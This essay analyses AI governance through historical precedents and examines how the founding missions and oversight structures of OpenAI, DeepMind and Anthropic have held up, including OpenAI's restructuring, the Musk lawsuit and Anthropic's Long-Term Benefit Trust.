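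Jeffrey Ding applies the same history to great powers. According to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding's 2024 book argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies rather than by dominating a few leading industries. Ding and Dafoe's military example is Russia, which had excellent electric mines but few electrical engineers or factories. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. To check that Russia was not simply behind in everything, they looked at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and found Russia much closer to Britain. The test is clever, though they acknowledge that a single case is limited evidence.

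How fast AI is moving compared with earlier technologies depends partly on which milestones are chosen. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts fourteen years from breakthrough to first usable product for electricity, and six for both computing and AI. But it treats Edison's station as part of the breakthrough and an 1896 transmission line from Niagara as the product, although the station was selling light to customers in 1882. Some effects of AI may not take decades. The paper also cites a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI.

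Critics doubt that the pace at which past technologies were adopted is a guide to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that very capable AI, unlike the dynamo, could learn on the job and remove the obstacles to its own adoption. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie in institutions that better software cannot reform. Their answer is persuasive for hospitals and courts but weaker for a software company that can change its methods in a week.

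The comparison with electricity is least helpful on deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, is much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. For these dangers they rely on better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

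### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harm did not appear.

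The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same site in 2017. The conference produced 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. When the institute asked for a pause in 2023, in the letter that Musk signed, no leading lab stopped.

Pausing was easier for the biologists than it would be for AI laboratories. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and none was yet selling anything made with the technique. The biologists also had a practical way to contain the danger, using a weakened bacterium, so they knew what would let them start again. An AI pause has no agreed equivalent.

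Asilomar also left decisions about public risk to the people who wanted to do the research. The organisers kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided that residents should have a say too, and delayed some of Harvard's experiments for months.

### Empire

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao argues that the leading AI companies behave like colonial empires. They take resources that are not theirs, especially writers' and artists' work and ordinary people's data. They rely on badly paid workers, such as the Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour sorting violent and sexual text for an OpenAI contractor. They employ or fund so many researchers that they influence what the public learns about AI. They justify this with a civilising mission, in which a good empire has to grow strong enough to beat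 an evil one. On Hao's reading, a founding mission explains what a company's power is for and also helps the company gain it.

The East India Company is probably the closest historical case. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter. By 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal, and Parliament spent decades trying to control it before the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

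Hao prefers smaller systems that communities build for their own purposes. Her example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that trained speech recognition software on recordings speakers had agreed to give.

The comparison draws attention to people whom the other precedents leave out, but it has a serious weakness. Empires conquered territory and killed people who resisted, whereas a user can close an account and a novelist can sue. Calling the companies empires also condemns them before anyone has looked at the evidence, and some of the evidence has needed correcting. Hao acknowledged a unit error behind a striking claim about how much water a planned Chilean data centre would use. The low pay and the unlicensed use of people's work are objectionable without reference to colonialism.

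### Should one body train the frontier models?

Governments could leave frontier training to competing companies or give it to a single project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes the most centralised version, in which only one secure international facility would be allowed to do AI research above a set level of capability. The five precedents support different choices.

| Precedent | Centralise training? | The answer fails if |
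|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes, in a national public agency | Other countries treat it as a bid for dominance |
| CERN | Yes, in a laboratory that many governments share | The results are too dangerous to publish |
| Electricity | No, concentrate on how people use AI | A model can do great harm before wide adoption |
| Asilomar | Not necessarily, if all labs accept common rules | One important lab refuses |
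| Empire | No, because concentrated power is the problem | Many small developers are harder to keep safe |

Apollo is the best argument for a single AI project, because NASA could stop all crewed Apollo flights after the Apollo 1 fire. Competing AI companies would each have to trust the others to stop too. But NASA could not pause the Soviet programme, and a national AI project would have no control over projects in other countries.

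*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with today's light regulation. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. Centralising development in a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of a harmful permanent regime from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgements.

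Narayanan and Kapoor add that a single barrier is brittle, because cheaper training would weaken both it and chip controls. Hao's comparison raises a different difficulty. Indians still lived under an empire after the Crown replaced the East India Company, so moving AI from companies to a government would not by itself satisfy people who object to concentrated power.

Much of the disagreement is about where the danger comes from. A single careful project makes sense if the worst accidents happen during training. It helps much less if the harm comes from how millions of people use the models, and it increases the danger if the main threat is the project's owner.

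### Using several precedents at once

Some researchers are wary of basing policy on a historical comparison this broad. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue in *AI is (not) the new* that such comparisons rarely specify which property the two technologies share, so regulators may target the wrong one. They distinguish between effects that follow from how a technology works and effects that depend on people's choices. For example, the printing press made identical copies possible wherever people used it, but its splitting of the Catholic Church also depended on translators and friendly princes. Boaz Barak goes further in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (Windows on Theory, 2023), arguing that modern AI is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to draw confident analogies.

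The usual reply is that people will reason from precedent whatever scholars advise. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes how Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued in 1965 over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. If officials are going to do this anyway, they should at least compare several precedents. Maas suggests asking which features of AI each precedent highlights, which it hides, and which other comparison would have fitted the same facts. For example, someone who thinks only of Apollo may never ask who gets to use the results, while thinking only of electricity may lead them to overlook what happens if a single model is dangerous.

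However, having several precedents available does not ensure that decision-makers will heed them. In 1965, George Ball, President Johnson's under secretary of state, argued against sending troops to Vietnam by citing France's defeat there eleven years earlier. His colleagues listened to his argument but still decided to send the troops.

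## What became of OpenAI's founding promises?

In 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to share their research, to make AI safe and beneficial, and to do so as a nonprofit with no need for financial return. In 2018 they added a promise not to race other AI developers. By the end of 2026 OpenAI needed to generate financial returns and had stopped sharing most of its research. Its nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

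### Openness

The founders never promised to publish everything. The 2015 certificate of incorporation committed OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", and within weeks Sutskever privately told colleagues that they need not share the science. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

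OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, it sold access to its main models and kept their weights private. With GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. The charter had not listed competition as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025, but only for two smaller models.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains no promise of open source, though two law scholars writing in Down To Earth describe open source as one of its two key principles. The charter commits OpenAI to "public goods" such as published research, so the retreat from openness broke the spirit of the 2015 launch more clearly than it broke the charter's text.

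### The mission in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) found six different wordings of its mission in OpenAI's returns.

| Tax years | Stated mission | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", with no need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; "openly share our plans and capabilities" | |
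| 2018–19 | The same, without the sentence about sharing openly | Openness goes |
| 2020 | The same, but "humanity" instead of "humanity as a whole" | Minor |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, with no need for financial return; develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | OpenAI becomes the builder |
| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", with no need for financial return | "Safely" arrives |
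| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | "Safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" go |

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission got the most attention. Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed it, thinks the change signals that OpenAI puts profit above the safety of its products. He also argues that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it.

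The absence of "safely" from OpenAI's new mission statement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gioino writes that every earlier return contained the word, but it first appeared in the return for 2022, though all the earlier versions mentioned safe AI. OpenAI had used the new sentence in its charter since 2018. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in the section on the year's work.

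Dropping the phrase about financial return reflected a real change at OpenAI. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. OpenAI did so three weeks before Altman signed the tax return in November 2025.

In 2021 OpenAI changed the mission stated in its tax returns, and the change deserved more notice than it got. Until then, its mission had been to help the world build safe AI, and its charter said it would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. For the next three years, its returns described a mission that only OpenAI could carry out.

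### The promise to stop and assist

In its charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

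The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the pledge in OpenAI's charter as a promise to give up the research if another company appeared close to AGI. The article left out the conditions about the rival's values and caution. OpenAI's leaders would have to judge whether a rival met those conditions, and they had founded the company because they did not trust Google to meet them.

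The suggested trigger also works badly in a close race. Suppose three careful rivals each have an independent 30 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But none of them alone has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI could go on competing with all three. The clause is better suited to a field with one clear leader, as DeepMind seemed to be in 2015, than to the crowded field that developed.

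The charter also says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety advocacy alone would not be enough, which gives the company a reason to compete hard until it has to stop. OpenAI has not publicly named any project that meets the conditions for stopping or explained how it would decide whether one does.

### Profit with a ceiling

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that by 2018 the board had recognised that the rising cost of computing power threatened the mission. GPT-3 needed more than 17,000 times as much computation as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but OpenAI raised only $130.5 million from donors, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees.

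OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, limiting the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the charter first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Altman later called the arrangement a "strange intermediate", saying that too little would happen at a nonprofit and too much at an ordinary company. In 2020 he explained the cap by saying that OpenAI, if it succeeded, might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should own that.

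The restructuring of October 2025 removed the ceiling on investors' returns. In return, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

Whether the public gained depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Call the total of all the capped claims C, and the total profit that OpenAI ever pays out P. Leaving aside the warrant, later share issues and the nonprofit's own small capped stake:

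- under the caps, the nonprofit gets P − C once P is larger than C
- under the new terms, it gets 0.26P
- the two are equal when P = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C

Below that point, the foundation gets more from its shares than it would have under the caps. If profits reach ten times C, the caps would have given it 90 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent now. The new terms are therefore better for the foundation if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse in the extreme case that led Altman to want a cap. OpenAI has not disclosed C, so outsiders cannot calculate the profit level above which the old terms would have been better for the foundation.

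### The AGI clause

OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, but its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. In his Senate testimony of May 2023, Altman listed this limit among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

Mezha's *Як тільки OpenAI досягне AGI, Microsoft втратить доступ до нових моделей компанії*, relaying a report in Wired, describes how the clause worked:

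1. OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had reached AGI, using the charter's definition.
2. It would then decide whether the AGI was "sufficient", meaning able to generate more than $100 billion in profit. Microsoft had to agree but could not object without good reason, and a court would settle any dispute.
3. Microsoft could not develop AGI by itself while the contract lasted.

The profit test undermined the safeguard because the nonprofit could have withheld AGI from the market only after AGI had proved its commercial value. Even if a system outperformed people at most work, Microsoft could have kept its rights until the system could also earn enough to repay the investors in full.

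*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause's wording changed. Under a deal from October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies. If he is right, Brockman's announcement of the era of AGI that September had no effect on the contract.

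### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed Brockman as a director. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

OpenAI told California's attorney general in its 2025 letter that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever". Over the following months it added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The charities and unions that had petitioned the attorney general said the employees had revolted because of their financial stakes, which OpenAI called outrageous and unsupported. The employees did have money at risk, since a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86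 billion was pending. But employees loyal to Altman would have signed the same staff letter, and the directors had given the staff almost no evidence for their decision.

Law scholars writing in Down To Earth conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to hold OpenAI to its mission. The board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and the dismissal took effect at once. But the directors had no control over the employees, who could leave, or over Microsoft, which supplied the computers. If the directors had stood by their decision, there might soon have been little left of OpenAI to govern.

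### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

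Both let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025, subject to conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and the foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in that mission or in who controls the company.

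OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns only 26 per cent of the company's stock, but a special class of shares lets it choose every director. Ebrahim therefore confuses ownership with control when inferring from the 26 per cent stake that the foundation has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. However, the foundation's board may give up the special shares. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

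Overlapping membership is a more serious weakness. A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card* found that only two of the foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. They were Kolter and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. The other nine sit on both boards, so they supervise themselves. They may soon answer to many more shareholders, since OpenAI is considering a stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

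Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that directors chosen by a nonprofit may still put profit first, because Delaware law permits it. The attorneys general addressed this objection only for safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying, prices or which products to build, the company's directors can weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as at any public benefit corporation.

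The safety promise is now more specific than anything in the 2015 launch statement, but it is harder to tell how well it works. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (late November 2026), Altman and Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They do not mention the foundation's committee, so the pause is evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes stop, but not that the nonprofit can force them to.

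### From the charter to "Our principles"

The day before the Microsoft announcement in April 2026, Altman published "Our principles", which covers much of the same ground as the charter.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | "Our principles" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same |
| Meaning of AGI | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | No definition |
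| Success by others | Fulfils the mission if OpenAI's work helped | Not mentioned; the goal is to put general AI in as many hands as possible |
| Power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration; make key decisions democratically, not only in AI labs |
| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"; minimise conflicts of interest | No equivalent; OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" |
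| Safety | Do the research that makes AGI safe and spread it to other developers | Alignment research, release in stages, and defences across society |
| Rivals | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
| Capability | Stay at the cutting edge | Advance carefully; build huge amounts of infrastructure |
| Publication | Publish most research now, less later; share more safety work | Nothing on publishing research |
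| Changing course | Nothing on revising the principles | Update positions, and be open about when, how and why |

The new text on rivals is weaker because Altman only expects that collaboration will sometimes be necessary, whereas OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing. But his version applies more widely. It covers governments and international agencies as well as other labs, and it does not require a rival to be ahead. The collaboration is meant to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", so a lab that took this seriously might slow down in cases the charter did not cover, such as the close race against three careful rivals described above.

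Altman did not withdraw the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. California's agreement requires the company to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and Delaware obtained a similar commitment. Not For Private Gain calls this an important concession, but says the stop-and-assist clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't. Changes to the charter are not on California's list of changes that require 21 days' notice.

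By November 2026 Altman and Brockman were proposing a different way to avoid a race, in which all the leading labs would accept common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They reject a race with a single winner but say that companies and countries must keep competing. In 2018 OpenAI was prepared to give way to a rival unilaterally, but it now wants rules that restrain all the leading labs together, so that the more cautious ones do not lose ground. This is more realistic with so many developers at the frontier, but it makes OpenAI's restraint depend much more on what the others do.

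### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued over OpenAI's founding promises in 2024. He claimed that the $38 million he gave in OpenAI's early years created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use a gift for the purpose attached to it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he said the money came with two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching the trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought $150 billion for charity, Altman's removal and an end to the for-profit structure.

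When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had no written contract, his lawyer answered that the relationship had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 she refused to block the restructuring. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling some of the emails "highly suggestive" but the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up". She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In early 2018 he had proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

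The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks in April and May 2026. Brockman revealed that his stake was worth about $30 billion, and two of the directors who had dismissed Altman testified about their decision. OpenAI's side argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, CBS News reported in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

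On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that, under the instructions on the verdict form, once the jurors found a claim too late they did not consider whether it was true. No court has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether its leaders enriched themselves unlawfully.

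Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. That may be difficult, because the finding was factual and the judge said substantial evidence supported it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also has to wait for a final judgment, since his antitrust claims in the same case are still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to make the May ruling final early. By autumn she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. On 26 November, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (Infobae, 2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. His company xAI has already filed an appeal, but it concerns trade secrets. An antitrust case that his companies brought in Texas goes to trial in March 2027.

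The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's case, and California reserved all its rights when it signed the 2025 agreement. They could still ask a court to decide the questions that the jury never reached.

### Did the mission need the money?

OpenAI argues that it could not have pursued the mission without capital, and that the nonprofit has been in control throughout. In its 2025 letter, it says that without that capital, better-funded companies with no charitable purpose would have overtaken it. The need for capital explains well why OpenAI set up a company in 2019, since donors had provided about 13 per cent of the billion dollars the founders announced. It also largely explains why OpenAI ended the profit caps. OpenAI says that many potential investors declined to invest in the old structure, and that those who did invest set conditions.

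OpenAI first tried to end nonprofit control, but the attorneys general made it keep it. Investors still funded the company, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. The need for capital therefore does not explain why OpenAI tried to end that control.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI set up a business in 2019 to pay for its mission, and that the business then became an end in itself. This explanation accounts better for the timing. OpenAI gave up the caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI just as very large profits, and perhaps AGI, were coming within reach, when those safeguards would have started to cost investors money. It accounts less well for the September pause, if OpenAI described the pause accurately.

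The defence also fits poorly with the 2018 charter, in which OpenAI treated a race in the late stages of AGI development as a danger that might oblige it to stop competing. In the 2025 letter, it gives spending by rivals such as xAI, Meta and Google as a reason to raise more money. OpenAI can reply that the charter never obliged it to give way to companies without a charitable mission. The letter's examples do not include Anthropic, the rival with the strongest claim to be "safety-conscious".

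## Did their missions bind DeepMind and Anthropic?

DeepMind's founders sold their company, then spent about seven years asking the buyer for independent oversight and never got it. Anthropic's founders built oversight into the company's share structure while it was still small. That arrangement remained in place after the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, but nobody outside the company has yet seen it used to stop anything.

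### What DeepMind asked of Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders wanted it to promise to keep their technology out of military use and to let a board that included outsiders oversee safety and ethics. The Economist's sister magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving such a board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Neither company has published that agreement, and Google never named the board's members.

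The board met at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk as host and Reid Hoffman among the outsiders, and did not meet again. By December both men were backing OpenAI, so DeepMind could not reasonably keep sharing its plans with them. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, Musk left the meeting thinking that Google did not intend to accept limits on its power.

The people who knew enough about AGI to oversee DeepMind, and cared enough to give up their time, were also the most likely to back a competitor. Any outside board in a small field has this problem.

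The founders then tried to regain some of their independence. Under a plan code-named Project Mario, DeepMind would have answered to a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either side would have needed two independents for a majority, so the independents would have settled every serious dispute between the companies. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind even though DeepMind's members and two independents could outvote it.

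DeepMind's managers wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Alphabet had little reason to agree. It already owned DeepMind outright, so the founders had no shares to withhold, though they could threaten to resign and take colleagues with them. In 2019 alone, Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. Google instead had a council made up mostly of its own executives review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

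In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. He gained far more computing power and became responsible for Google's main models. But the merger made it less clear what the 2014 promises covered, since a condition about "DeepMind's technology" is hard to apply once DeepMind and Google build their models together.

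### What remained by 2026

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a defence contract, Google itself publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that language in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned over the deal in June after months of arguing against it internally.

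Google either thought the 2014 condition had lapsed, thought it did not cover Gemini, or broke it. Nobody outside Google could read the condition or enforce it. The employees' protest in 2018 had produced a written pledge, but after the 2026 protest Google kept the contract, and some London staff began trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service instead.

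On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. He also became Alphabet's chief scientist and continued to run its drug discovery company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, working from California as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, so DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. One engineer told Nolan that colleagues were upset about "losing some of the separation from Alphabet". A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit had not changed.

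The reshuffle probably had more to do with Google's delayed models than with safety, because the company was well behind OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. But it removed someone who had wanted outside oversight from the post where he could best have pressed for it. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left Google the same day to start a public benefit corporation. He said his new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which was harder at a listed company like Google. That difficulty applies to DeepMind as well.

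### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company concedes that this was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. All the pressure on them therefore comes from one side. The trust is supposed to supply pressure from the other side. It works as follows:

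1. The trust alone holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value.
2. Class T elects and removes some of the directors. The number started at one out of five and was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years.
3. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic decide how to vote the stock. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive.
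4. The trustees receive advance notice of some major decisions. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets.

The third step in principle reduces DeepMind's difficulty but does not remove it, because a trustee with no stake who faces yearly re-election is easier to replace than a billionaire host. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

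In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders can change them together. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change them without the trustees' consent, though the required supermajority grows over time.

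Critics have concentrated on that last route. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that stockholders might be able to overrule the trust whenever it mattered. It also questions a clause that lets the company and long-standing groups of large stockholders enforce the trust agreement, while the public, whose interests the trust exists to protect, cannot. Anthropic, which declined in 2023 to recommend the design to others, answers that the trust is an experiment and that a failsafe is prudent because such experiments rarely come out right on the first try. That is a fair defence of having some way to make changes, but it does not explain why the people with the most money at stake should be able to act without the trustees.

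### Whom the trust has chosen

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Besides Christiano, they were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair. Later trustees have tended to come from national security and law. They include Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

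The directors whom the trust has appointed, by contrast, include several business executives. Jay Kreps runs the software company Confluent, Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix and Vas Narasimhan heads the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan was appointed in 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

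None of these four became known for work in AI safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had good reason to want Narasimhan because he has taken more than 35 medicines through one of the world's most heavily regulated industries. People like him know how to ask whether a product is ready. But on a technical question, such as whether a test can detect a model that hides its abilities, they will depend on the trustees, outside reviewers or the managers they are supposed to supervise.

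### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust now holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The listing also gave the seven co-founders protected voting power. Their company, Founder LLC, holds one Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share.

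| Holder | Shares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| Seven co-founders | Class F | 50.1 per cent of votes on other matters, including the remaining three directors |
| Public investors | Class A | One vote per share, 49.9 per cent in total |
| Employees | Class E | Votes on limited matters |
| Strategic partners | Class N | Generally no votes |

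Public investors cannot outvote either the trust or the founders, which makes the trust much safer from them. If a change to the trust's powers took 75 per cent of all votes and the founders' Class F share counted, public investors could not make the change alone, because they would have at most 49.9 per cent. The founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need only half of the remaining votes. They also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. So the trust's survival could depend mainly on the goodwill of the founders, two of whom are the chief executive and the president it is supposed to hold to account.

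The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade its four directors to do it, or replace those who refused. If one of the four sided with the other three directors against dismissal, the vote would fail, at least until the trust removed that director. OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 that a lawful dismissal may not last if the staff threaten to leave, and Anthropic's share classes don't protect against that.

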